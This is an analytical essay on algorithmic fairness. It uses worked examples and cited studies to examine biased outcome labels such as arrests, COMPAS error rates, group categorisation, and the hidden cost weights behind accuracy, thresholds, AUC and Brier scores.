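Extra information can do harm when the label is biased. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital's data to train two models to predict cost. One used 128 facts about patients' current health, and the other used those facts plus past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year and selected more Black patients. The added facts helped the larger model identify people who would spend a lot, many of whom were not especially ill.

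### When a fifth of one group's offences go unrecorded

Researchers in the health study could compare the label with something closer to the truth, but courts usually can't. They might therefore miss errors in the label like the one in this invented example. A tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and half of each group go on to offend. The police catch every offender in group A but miss 20% of those in group B, whether or not the tool flagged them.

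| | Group A | Group B in reality | Group B in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Offenders flagged | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| Non-offenders | 500 | 500 | 600 |
| Non-offenders flagged | 100 | 75 | 155 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 15% | 26% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 84% | 67% |

In reality, the tool wrongly flags a larger share of harmless people in group A. In the records, it appears to treat group B worse. The tool flagged 80 of the 100 offenders whom the police missed, and the records count all 80 as harmless people wrongly flagged:

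recorded false positive rate = (75 + 80) / (500 + 100) = 26%

The size and direction of the error depend on how many of the unrecorded offenders the tool had flagged. If it had flagged all 100, B's recorded false positive rate would be 29%. If it had flagged none, the rate would be 12.5%, and the gap that disadvantages A would look larger than it is.

The false negative rate is correct in the example because the offenders in the records are a representative sample of all offenders. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove a related result about a firm that learns whom to accept from records in which an earlier decision-maker mislabelled some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. If the firm designs its rule to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity on those records, the rule also satisfies that criterion on correctly labelled records.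 This is not true of equal false positive rates or equalised odds.

Demographic parity still holds when an earlier decision-maker overlooked qualified members of a group, because it does not use the outcome label. Equal opportunity still holds only if the decision-maker was equally likely to overlook any qualified member of the group. Liao and Naghizadeh find that other criteria are more robust to other kinds of error, so an auditor would need to know how the records went wrong before choosing a criterion for its robustness.

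### How much error the COMPAS findings can tolerate

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) asked how many reoffenders would have to be missing from the records to overturn the findings about COMPAS. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that the police never arrested innocent people and that the records for Black defendants were complete, so the only errors came from white defendants who reoffended without being caught.

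A small number of these hidden reoffenders could overturn the finding that COMPAS was calibrated by race. In one standard test, calibration could fail if they made up 4% of white defendants, and at 7% it failed however they were distributed across the scores. In a second test, which compares the races at each score, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make calibration fail if all of them had a score of 8.

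The figure of 20 people is a worst case, and failing the test shows that a difference is statistically detectable, not that it is large. But a tool that passes such a test when the outcome is arrest could easily fail it when the outcome is crime.

The gaps in error rates are more robust. Fogliato and colleagues supposed that white defendants had really reoffended as often as Black defendants, which would require 12% of white defendants to have reoffended without being recorded. The gaps grew in most of the scenarios they considered. This counts against a common response to the impossibility theorems, that the gaps merely reflect different base rates and might vanish if the base rates were equal.

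By their formula, if 12% of white defendants in ProPublica's data were hidden reoffenders, the true false positive rate for white defendants would be between 5% and 29%, still well below the 45% for Black defendants. The gap would reverse only if there were more than about 710 hidden reoffenders, or 29% of all white defendants, and COMPAS had rated every one of them low risk. But 33 hidden reoffenders whom COMPAS had flagged would be enough to make its flags more reliable for white defendants than for Black ones. Correcting the sampling mistake that Barenstein found would change these numbers somewhat, but unrecorded offending by white defendants would still be a bigger threat to Northpointe's defence than to ProPublica's criticism.

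Label error can also make a tool look worse than it is. Using data from Pennsylvania, Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score that seemed to overstate the risk of white offenders. It could have passed the same calibration test on actual reoffending if about 7% of the white people who reoffended were not arrested for it.

It isn't obvious which group's offences the records miss more often. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, Fogliato and colleagues report limited evidence that differences in policing are not a major factor.

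*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that white offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for assault and robbery. One explanation it offers is that the police put fewer resources into solving less serious violent crimes against Black victims. It also warns that the estimated effect of race depends on which crimes researchers include. An auditor who assumes that arrests always overstate offending by Black people could therefore correct the data in the wrong direction.

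### Accuracy about arrests and accuracy about crime

Forcing a model to satisfy a fairness criterion often lowers its measured accuracy, which critics see as a drawback of fairness. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reply in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that the models used there lose accuracy in predicting rearrest, which is not what the public needs protection from.

They first trained a simple model on COMPAS data and compared its predictions with the data. They report a disparate impact ratio of 0.48 in the data and 0.38 in the predictions, where 1 would mean equal treatment. Such ratios usually compare how often groups receive a good result, but these compare how often groups receive a high-risk rating. People who were not Black received one 48% as often as Black people in the data and 38% as often in the predictions.

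Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a model to reproduce COMPAS's ratings, and it exaggerated a disparity in those ratings. They conclude that ordinary models amplify the bias in their data, but the evidence supports a narrower claim, because it doesn't show that COMPAS had exaggerated a disparity in arrests.

They then adjusted the model to satisfy demographic parity and checked its predictions against rearrest records. Early in the article "positive" means a high-risk rating, but in these results it means a low-risk rating, so the "false positives" that increased were people rated low-risk who were then arrested again.

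| | Black people, original model | Black people, adjusted model | Others, original model | Others, adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested but rated low risk | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
| Not rearrested but rated high risk | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| All people rated high risk | 218 of 621 | 14 of 621 | 82 of 623 | 9 of 623 |

The adjusted model came close to parity by rating almost everyone low risk, and a court could get nearly the same result without a model.

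Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that the adjusted model makes more mistakes in predicting arrests, but argue that these are not necessarily mistakes in predicting crime. They cite a research review that found police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white suspects. If arrests overstate how often Black people offend, a model that rates more Black people as low risk may predict crime more accurately. They concede that a fairness constraint could also overcorrect.

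The general point is sound, since in the health study the model that predicted illness was worse at predicting costs but better at finding sick people. Obermeyer and colleagues could check this against measures of illness, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have no equivalent measure of crime. The adjusted model rated 250 of the 262 rearrested Black people low risk. That would leave public safety unharmed only if nearly all the additional rearrests it missed reflected biased policing or offences too minor to matter.

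A milder adjustment supports their argument better. When they aimed for equalised odds instead, the total number of mistakes among 1,244 people rose only from 292 to 300, but the mix of mistakes changed much more. Wrongful high-risk ratings fell from 141 to 39, while low-risk ratings for people who were rearrested rose from 151 to 261.

Critics of such constraints can reply that courts have no better label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues think it may be impossible to directly estimate the risk that someone will actually commit a crime, partly because official records omit crimes that nobody reports. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves say that relying on rearrest may be inevitable. Rearrests for violence are closer to what a judge wants to predict, but they are rare, so it is hard to train a model on them.

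On this view, a fairness constraint replaces a flawed measurement with a guess about the size and direction of its flaws, and a wrong guess could lead to more victims. The worry is greatest for violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that equalising false positive rates would increase violent crime by released defendants. If the police are less likely to solve assaults and robberies by Black offenders, as *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* suggests, the true increase could be larger than an estimate based on arrests.

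Neither side can settle the matter with arrest data alone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome for at least a small sample where possible. Otherwise, they suggest simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions to see which conclusions still hold.

### Who counts as a member of a group

Comparing groups also requires somebody to assign each person to a group. Race, gender and disability are constructs too, and people disagree about what they are. A woman may regard herself as Black, look white to a police officer and appear as "other" in a court file. A man's passport may list him as female. People are disabled by one definition if they have a certain medical condition, and by another if stairs, forms or working hours exclude them.

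The best group categories depend partly on what unfairness the auditor suspects. An auditor checking whether officers judge people by their appearance needs to know what race the officers perceived. One checking whether a clinic serves people who consider themselves disabled should ask the patients, since a list of diagnoses would leave some of them out.

Obermeyer and colleagues grouped patients by the race and ethnicity they had reported to the hospital. They classified patients as Black if they identified as Black, even if they also named another race, and as white only if they gave no other race or ethnicity. They acknowledge that this prevented them from studying people with more than one racial or ethnic identity. Amsterdam compared applicants by nationality, so a Dutch citizen with Moroccan parents could count as Dutch even if a caseworker treated her as a foreigner.

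Merging groups can make one group's experience look like another's. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report similar results for Black and Hispanic people, but their figures suggest that the "Hispanic" category also includes the Black people. Of the 1,244 people, 731 are in the "Hispanic" category and 621 are in the "Black" category, so the two must overlap. If everyone in the Black category is also in the Hispanic one, 110 people are Hispanic and not Black. On that assumption, the original model made the following mistakes:

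| | Not rearrested | Of these, rated high risk | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 359 | 63 | 18% |
| Hispanic and not Black | 84 | 4 | 5% |
| The two combined | 443 | 67 | 15% |
| Everyone else | 360 | 23 | 6% |

The combined category suggests that the model wrongly flagged Hispanic people more than twice as often as everyone else. When the groups are measured separately, the Hispanic group's rate is slightly lower than everyone else's, and the whole disadvantage falls on Black people. The 5% is imprecise because it comes from only 84 people, but it gives no sign of the bias that the combined figure implies.

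Checking race and gender separately can completely hide a gap. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 16% of Black women, 4% of Black men, 4% of white women and 16% of white men, and the four groups are the same size. The false positive rate is 10% for women, for men, for Black people and for white people, although Black women are wrongly flagged four times as often as Black men. Dividing people into finer groups would reveal the gap, but smaller groups give less reliable rates, and no audit can examine every combination of traits.

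When an organisation has no record of race, an auditor may infer it from names and addresses. Suppose the true false positive rates of two equally large groups are 30% and 10%, and the method assigns a random 20% of each group to the other. The measured rates will be 26% and 14%, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. Real errors are unlikely to be random. A method that relies on addresses will more easily recognise Black people who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, whom the police may treat differently from Black people who live elsewhere.

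Leaving race out of a model does not solve these problems. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a health-risk model that uses family history, which medical records capture less completely for some racial groups than for others, so the same blank entry can mean different things for different patients. A version of the model that ignored race underestimated the risks of Black participants. They made up 66% of the half of participants that this version rated most at risk, compared with 74% in a version that took race into account.

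Adjusting for race here moved Black patients into higher risk categories, whereas earlier researchers had worried that it would move them into lower ones and deprive them of care. But race was a crude proxy for the quality of a person's records, because a Black patient with a complete family history would receive the same adjustment as one whose history nobody had recorded.

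## The assumption that all errors cost the same

An auditor with accurate outcome labels and sensible group categories can count a tool's mistakes correctly. But to combine the mistakes into one number, the auditor also needs a view about how bad each one is, and many common measures simply count every mistake as one. This equal-cost assumption bundles together three claims:

- A false positive is as bad as a false negative.
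- The same error is as bad for a member of one group as for a member of another.
- Errors are equally bad in every category the measure pools, such as kinds of case, protected characteristics or possible answers.

Two types of error can be equally bad even if the same error is worse for some people than for others. An examiner may think that failing a strong candidate is as bad as passing a weak one, and also that a wrongful fail is worse for candidates who can't afford to retake the exam.

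### False positives and false negatives

Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Framing the AI Fairness Question?* points out. Developers nevertheless use it to compare groups. *OmniFair* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that lets programmers specify the fairness rule a model must satisfy, and its sample code compares groups by accuracy.

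Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show what this assumes by treating accuracy as a special case of a more general measure. Perfect prediction costs nothing, each false positive costs c, and each false negative costs 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. They call the average cost per person regret:

regret = c × (false positives / everyone) + (1 − c) × (false negatives / everyone)

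The cost ratio is c to 1 − c, so if c is 5/6, a false positive is five times as bad as a false negative. If c is 1/2, both errors have a weight of one half, and regret is half the share of people the tool misclassifies. Accuracy is one minus that share, so

accuracy = 1 − 2 × regret at c = 1/2

Anyone who ranks tools by accuracy therefore ranks them as if the two errors were equally bad.

The assumption that all errors are equally harmful matters for fairness when groups suffer different mixes of errors. Suppose a tool makes 200 errors per 1,000 people in each of two groups. The harm in the table is the number of errors of each kind multiplied by the harm one such error does.

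| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 150 | 50 |
| False negatives | 50 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Harm if the cost ratio is 1 to 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Harm if the cost ratio is 5 to 1 | 800 | 400 |
| Harm if the cost ratio is 1 to 5 | 400 | 800 |

If a false positive is r times as bad as a false negative, the harm is 150r + 50 for A and 50r + 150 for B. The difference is 100 × (r − 1), so equal accuracy would mean equal harm only if r were exactly 1.

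Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call this pattern "disparate asymmetry" and give COMPAS as an example. On ProPublica's counts, the tool misclassified 36% of Black defendants and 33% of white ones, which is a fairly small gap. But per 1,000 defendants, there were 218 false positives and 144 false negatives for Black defendants, compared with 142 and 188 for white defendants. At a cost ratio of 5 to 1, the harm is about 1,230 for Black defendants and 900 for white ones. At 1 to 5 it is about 940 and 1,080, so the order reverses. (The sampling mistake that Barenstein found inflates the false negatives in these totals.)

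The two errors are sometimes equally bad. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) suggests, in a table of fairness measures, that equal accuracy suits cases like deciding whether to give someone left-handed or right-handed scissors. In other decisions, one error is worse than the other. Cofone and Strandburg cite Blackstone's ten-to-one principle for criminal trials and argue that refusing food stamps to a family that needs them is almost certainly worse than giving them to a family that doesn't.

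Cofone and Strandburg add that making one kind of error more often than the other can be reasonable even when both are equally bad, because one may take fewer resources to prevent. It can also be self-serving. A lender afraid of defaults may turn away many people who would have repaid, and an official may avoid whichever mistake a supervisor is more likely to notice. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore ask decision-makers to justify the imbalance. Decision-makers who report only accuracy avoid having to do so, because an accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors of each kind they made.

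"Equal costs" can be misleading. The costs c and 1 − c come from a model of weather warnings that A. Angstrom published in 1922. Protecting yourself costs c whether or not the storm comes, and being caught unprotected costs 1. Needless protection is therefore a mistake that costs c. Going without protection when the storm comes is a mistake that costs only 1 − c, because protection would have cost c. At c = 1/2 the two mistakes are equally costly, but protection is half as bad as being caught unprotected. Flores and colleagues apply this to prostate cancer, where a missed case can kill and unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. In their view, judging a screening tool by accuracy amounts to treating erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death.

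### The cost ratio behind a threshold

Most classifiers produce a score and flag everyone above a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold chooses how much weight to give false positives relative to false negatives, even if they never say so.

Take a person whose calibrated score is p. Flagging this person is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c. Leaving them alone is a mistake with probability p and has an expected cost of p × (1 − c). Flagging is the better choice when

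p × (1 − c) > (1 − p) × c

which simplifies to p > c. The best threshold is therefore c itself. Working backwards, someone who uses a threshold of t acts as if

cost of a false positive : cost of a false negative = t : (1 − t)

| Threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 |
| 3% | 1 to 32 |
| 1.66% | 1 to 59 |

The last two rows are real thresholds for prescribing the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer. Flores and colleagues report that experts disagree about how high the risk should be. The historical standard was 1.66%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends 3%. By this reasoning, the older standard implies that a missed cancer is 59 times as bad as an unnecessary prescription, and the newer one implies that it is 32 times as bad.

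Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) note in *Threshold Choice Methods* that some common methods use a 50% threshold unless a developer changes it. A developer who keeps this default weights false positives and false negatives 1 to 1, even without having considered the setting.

A threshold does not always reflect a judgement about the relative costs of errors. A clinic with 50 places may take the 50 patients with the highest scores, so its cut-off depends on how many places it has. Inferring costs from a threshold also requires calibrated scores. If people in one group who score 50% really have a 40% chance of the outcome, applying a 50% threshold to them amounts to treating a false positive as only two thirds as bad as a false negative (40 to 60), whatever the developer intended.

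### Measures that don't need a threshold

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by evaluating the scores directly. This still relies on an assumption about costs, because it replaces one cost ratio with an average over many.

A popular measure of this kind is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so it depends only on how the model ranks people. Flores and colleagues draw on a 2009 result by the statistician David Hand, which applies to calibrated scores. With p now standing for the base rate,

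AUC = 1 − (average regret) / (2 × p × (1 − p))

The average covers many values of c, which come from the model's own scores. If most of a model's scores are near 5%, its AUC mostly reflects a cost ratio of about 1 to 19. For a rival model with most scores near 50%, the ratio is about 1 to 1. Two groups scored by the same model can also differ in this way, so an auditor who finds equal AUCs may have weighted the groups' errors by different cost ratios. Flores and colleagues object that the spread of a model's scores doesn't indicate how harmful a missed cancer is.

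Hernández-Orallo and colleagues defend the AUC by showing that it tracks average cost, with every value of c given equal weight, if users decide what share of people to flag instead of what score to require. But their rule for choosing that share is odd for many purposes. Under it, someone who thinks a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm would flag 80% of people, even for a disease that only 2% of them have. The AUC makes more sense when a hospital will have a limited number of beds but doesn't yet know how many, and Flores and colleagues also accept it for that case.

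The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. It is also an average of regret over cost ratios. To see this for one person, suppose they have a score of s and the threshold is always set to c.

- If they lack the outcome, they are a false positive whenever c is below s. Adding up the cost c from 0 to s gives s² / 2.
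- If they have the outcome, they are a false negative whenever c is above s. Adding up the cost 1 − c from s to 1 gives (1 − s)² / 2.

The squared errors are s² and (1 − s)², so

average regret over all values of c = Brier score / 2

Flores and colleagues leave the 2 out of this result in their main text but include it in the proof in their appendix. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues get exactly the Brier score because they scale the two costs to add up to 2 instead of 1. The constant makes no difference when comparing models.

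The Brier score's assumption is more transparent than the AUC's, since the score weights every value of c equally for every model. But equal weights suit few real decisions. The disputed tamoxifen thresholds, from 1.66% to 3%, cover little more than 1% of the range, so nearly all of the score reflects trade-offs that no doctor in that debate is proposing.

Averaging only over the disputed range can change which model looks best. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer, one of which they had trained for a threshold of 2%. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others. It had the best score when they averaged only over the disputed range, with about 18% less regret than the others.

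Accuracy can be defended in a similar way. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that if the threshold is fixed and every value of c is equally likely, the average cost depends only on the total number of errors, because c and 1 − c both average 1/2. On this reading, people can use accuracy because they don't know the costs, without believing that the costs are equal.

This defence is reasonable when someone must evaluate a tool without knowing how others will use it. It is much weaker for a court or a cancer clinic, where people may be unsure of the exact ratio but know which error is worse. It also does little for the groups in the 200-error example. Their harms are equal when averaged across all possible costs, but one group does worse at every ratio except 1 to 1.

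Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences to see how common these measures are. Among the papers with yes/no classifiers, about 56% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, reported accuracy, as did about 61% at FAccT, which specialises in fairness. At CHIL, a health conference, 34% reported accuracy and 79% the AUC. The team checked only a few papers by hand, and a paper that reports accuracy may report other measures too. Still, fairness researchers reported accuracy at least as often as machine-learning researchers in general.

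### When the same error does more harm to one group

Even an auditor who compares only false positives across groups assumes that each one does the same harm in every group. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, questions this assumption for loans, because the same amount of money matters more to people who have less.

Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 of 500 qualified applicants in a poorer group and 100 of 500 in a richer one. The false negative rate is 20% in both, so the lender satisfies equal opportunity. Now suppose that a loan would have added $2,000 to each person's income, which is $20,000 in the poorer group and $100,000 in the richer one. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. On that assumption, each refusal costs

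- ln(22,000 / 20,000) = 0.095 in the poorer group
- ln(102,000 / 100,000) = 0.020 in the richer group

The poorer group bears nearly five times as much harm from the same number of errors. To equalise the harm, the lender would have to wrongly refuse nearly five times as many people in the richer group, for example 168 compared with 35. A refused applicant from the richer group could fairly object that they would have repaid just as reliably.

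Ramnarayan proposes grouping applicants by income and making fewer wrongful refusals in the low-income groups. This avoids treating a wealthy member of a poor group as if they were poor, but it requires a good estimate of how much an error hurts each person. Altman, Wood and Vayena (2018) argue more generally that any evaluation of algorithmic fairness must consider foreseeable effects on people's well-being.

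Measuring harm doesn't always favour the disadvantaged, however. A week in jail costs someone who earns $2,000 a week four times as much in lost wages as someone who earns $500. An auditor who counted harm in dollars would conclude that wrongly jailing the richer person was four times as bad. Many people would find that repugnant and prefer to value a week of liberty equally for everyone. For them, the assumption of equal harm is a moral commitment they can defend rather than an oversight.

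The argument for using one threshold for everyone depends on the same assumption, so Long allows a higher threshold for a group that wrongful detentions harm more. If a wrongful detention were three times as bad as a missed offence for one group and as bad as a missed offence for another, the threshold rule would give 75% for the first group and 50% for the second.

Cofone and Strandburg write that if two groups have the same pattern of errors, it is reasonable to conclude the tool is unbiased. That may be right about the tool's predictions, but the errors can still burden one group more than the other. In their own discussion of credit, a mistaken approval can harm the applicant it seems to help, because someone who can't repay the loan may end up worse off. The defaults may also reinforce a stereotype about the person's group and reduce other members' credit scores.

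False positives and false negatives can also harm different people. When a court wrongly detains someone, that person suffers, but when it wrongly releases someone, the victim of that person's next crime does. The Bipartisan Policy Center describes a college that uses a tool to predict who will graduate. The college's graduation rate falls if it admits someone who drops out, but if it rejects someone who would have graduated, the applicant loses an education and society loses the benefit.

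In the 200-error example, suppose that a false positive is a wrongful detention and a false negative is a crime by someone the court released. At a cost ratio of 5 to 1, the total for group A is 800, of which 750 falls on the detained people and 50 on victims, who may belong to any group. For group B, 250 falls on the detained people and 150 on victims. If an auditor counts only the harm to the people judged, A bears three times as much as B at any cost ratio. The ratio matters only if the auditor also counts the harm to victims, and a policy that ignored them would be hard to justify.

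*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) considers only the costs to the people judged. If every rejection counts as a cost, equal costs across groups amount to demographic parity, and if only the rejection of a qualified person counts, they amount to a variant of equal opportunity. So a disagreement about these two criteria may be a disagreement about whether an unqualified applicant loses anything that matters by being rejected.

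### Averages over cases, characteristics and answers

Organisations often want one figure for a tool that makes many kinds of decisions. If they take a plain average, an improvement in a trivial category can hide a serious failure elsewhere. Suppose a city uses a tool for three kinds of application and measures the gap between two groups' wrongful refusal rates, in percentage points.

| | Old version | New version |
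|---|---|---|
| Emergency food aid | 2 | 11 |
| Parking permits | 10 | 8 |
| Library cards | 12 | 2 |
| Plain average | 8 | 7 |
| Average with food aid counted ten times | 3.5 | 10 |

The new version looks slightly better on the unweighted average, although one group now has much more trouble getting food. The weight of ten is arbitrary, but so is equal weighting, which few people would choose for food aid and library cards.

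The same problem arises when an auditor averages gaps across protected characteristics. Even with equal weights, a reduction in the racial gap can offset an increase in the gap against disabled people. An auditor who chose equal weights because they refuse on principle to rank the two kinds of discrimination may also object to offsetting one against the other.

Researchers haven't agreed on how to combine the results for several groups. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried three ways in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*. Suppose a tool's detection rate for a disease is 20 percentage points lower in a group of 500 people than in a reference group, and 2 points lower in a group of 9,500.

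| Method | Combined gap |
|---|---|
| Weight each group by its size | 2.9 points |
| Weight each group equally | 11 points |
| Take the largest gap | 20 points |

Weighting each group's gap by the group's size treats each person's disadvantage as equally important, but a small group then has little effect on the result. Using only the largest gap protects the worst-off group but ignores improvements for anyone else. When Nakamoto and colleagues compare candidate models, they also count a group's gap as zero if the group does better than the reference group, so that one group's advantage can't cancel another's disadvantage.

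Without such a safeguard, cancellation is easy to miss. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that errors in estimating a model can raise one group's risk and lower another's while the weighted total barely changes. Opposite stereotypes can similarly cancel out in bias scores for language models.

Tools with more than two possible answers pool errors in a less obvious way. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) discusses a lender that sorts applicants into prime, subprime and reject. An applicant who belongs in the subprime category can be wrongly upgraded or wrongly rejected, and the paper imagines a lender that rejects 15% of these applicants in one group and 45% in another. Suppose the lender classifies half of them correctly in both groups:

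| What happens to subprime applicants | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 50% | 50% |
| Wrongly upgraded to prime | 35% | 5% |
| Wrongly rejected | 15% | 45% |

Equal opportunity, applied to each class, compares only the first row, where there is no gap. The paper also describes a stricter criterion, off-diagonal equality, which compares each kind of error separately and would show the difference. Three classes produce six kinds of error and ten produce 90, so an auditor who wants a manageable result will be tempted to average them.

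### Criteria that keep errors apart

*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) points out that many group criteria compare the groups' average cost but differ in what they count as a cost. Some ignore one kind of error. Equal opportunity, for example, gives no weight to false positives. Nakamoto and colleagues think this is appropriate for kidney disease, because the benefit of a diagnosis far exceeds the harm of a false alarm. A doctor who thought the treatment dangerous could challenge this stated judgement about costs.

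Equalised odds relies less on the assumption because it compares false positives and false negatives separately across groups. If both gaps are zero, nobody needs to say which error is worse. *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021) suggests that requiring both gaps to be zero may be too strict when the two errors do similar social harm. Someone who cares only about total harm could then accept more of one error in exchange for fewer of the other.

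Equal error rates don't guarantee equal harm per person when base rates differ. Suppose a tool has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 20% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 100 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| Harm if the cost ratio is 5 to 1 | 600 | 840 |
| Harm if the cost ratio is 1 to 5 | 600 | 360 |

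The tool satisfies equalised odds and is 80% accurate in both groups, yet it harms them unequally at both ratios. A defender of equalised odds can answer that fairness means comparing people in the same position. An innocent person has the same 20% chance of a false alarm in either group, and the second group has more false alarms only because it has more innocent people. This should satisfy anyone who thinks individuals are owed equal chances, but not someone worried about the total burden on a community.

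*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes another criterion, treatment equality, which requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same in each group. It would detect the problem in the 200-error example, where the ratio is 1 to 3 in group A and 3 to 1 in group B. But it doesn't depend on the number of errors. A tool would pass even if it made 10 false negatives and 5 false positives in one group, and 100 false negatives and 50 false positives in another group of the same size.

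Real tools rarely satisfy equalised odds exactly, so a developer usually has to choose between imperfect ones. Suppose one tool has a gap of 2 percentage points in false positive rates and 10 in false negative rates, and another has gaps of 8 and 3. If the developer adds the gaps, the second tool is better, with a total of 11 against 12. If a gap in false positives matters five times as much, the first is better, with a weighted total of 20 against 43. Averaging the gaps or looking only at the larger one also treats a point of either gap as equally serious. *No-Free-Fairness* adds that differences can obscure disproportionate harm when errors are rare. Error rates of 1% and 3% differ by two points, as do rates of 40% and 42%, but in the first case one group's risk is three times the other's.

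A developer doesn't have to weigh false positives against false negatives if one tool has smaller gaps between groups for both. That tool is better on this test whatever the weights. Similarly, if one group suffers more of both errors per person than another, and each error harms its members at least as much, the first group is worse off whatever the weights. COMPAS made more false positives about Black defendants and more false negatives about white ones, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it.

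## What changes when the costs of errors are stated

Suppose two auditors examine a tool that has assessed 1,000 people in each of two groups. It made 120 false positives and 60 false negatives in group A, and 90 and 80 in group B. The first auditor adds up all the errors and reports that A fares slightly worse, with 180 against 170. The second counts only false negatives and reports that B fares worse, with 80 against 60. Both counts are correct, but the first auditor treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, while the second gives false positives no weight. If neither states these weights, readers may think the auditors disagree about the data.

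Unstated weights may come from a software default, such as a 50% threshold, or from the pressures on whoever makes the decision. In UVA Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a podcast, the economist Megan Stevenson explains that a judge who releases someone who goes on to commit a serious crime may face bad press or even lose the job. If the judge detains someone who would have done no harm, nobody finds out. A judge under that pressure may act as if wrongful detention matters little without having concluded that it does, and the detained person can't contest a weighting that nobody has written down.

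### How Philadelphia chose a ratio

Philadelphia's probation department had to state how much worse it is to miss a serious offender than to supervise a harmless person intensively, because its software required a number before a model could be built. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes how the department used models based on the work of the criminologist Richard Berk to decide how closely to supervise people. A case was high risk if the model predicted a murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or sexual crime within two years.

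The department's leaders first answered that failing to flag someone who is later charged with a serious crime was ten times as bad as flagging someone who is not, a cost ratio of 1 to 10. The resulting model rated far more people high risk than the department could supervise. The threshold rule helps explain this, because at 1 to 10 the best policy is to flag anyone whose risk is above 1/11, or about 9%. In the data behind the department's third model, 9.7% of cases led to a serious charge, so even a person of average risk would have been flagged.

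The leaders had worked out that they could handle about 15% of cases as high risk. After several attempts they accepted a model with these results:

| | Serious charge within two years | No serious charge |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 7,112 | 11,700 |
| Not rated high risk | 4,468 | 96,655 |

The model classified 86.5% of cases correctly, which is less accurate than rating nobody high risk, which would have been right 90.3% of the time. But if a missed offender is k times as bad as needless supervision, the total harm is 11,580k when nobody is rated high risk and 11,700 + 4,468k with the model, so the model is better whenever k is above 1.65. The department's leaders put k well above that and so had a reason to use the model, while someone who thought the two errors equally bad had a reason to reject it. Similarly, *Comparing Conventional and Machine Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment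 in Domestic Abuse* finds that machine learning based on a risk questionnaire beats conventional predictions if false negatives are treated as worse than false positives.

Barnes and Hyatt report a final ratio of about 2.6, which they get by dividing the 11,700 false positives by the 4,468 false negatives. But the number of errors a tool makes doesn't reveal how bad anyone thinks they are. Take the earlier example of a court that detained anyone with at least a 50% chance of reoffending. It weighed the two errors equally in every group, yet it made 16 false positives and 6 false negatives in one group and 6 and 16 in another. Dividing the counts would suggest that the court held opposite views about the two groups. (Hellman's ratio of error rates has the same weakness.)

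The figure of 2.6 also partly reflects how many officers the department had. A staff shortage is a good reason to flag fewer people, but it doesn't make a missed robbery less serious. The same ratio also covers very different crimes. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest*, the department weighed someone being killed against someone receiving more supervision than they needed. That comparison suits the earliest models, which predicted only murder and attempted murder, better than the later ones, which also predicted robbery. Barnes and Hyatt describe needless supervision as, to a degree, a waste of the agency's resources, but a probationer who missed work to attend appointments would have counted the missed work. Critics can raise these points because the department's reasoning is public.

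### Asking whether a flag helps or hurts

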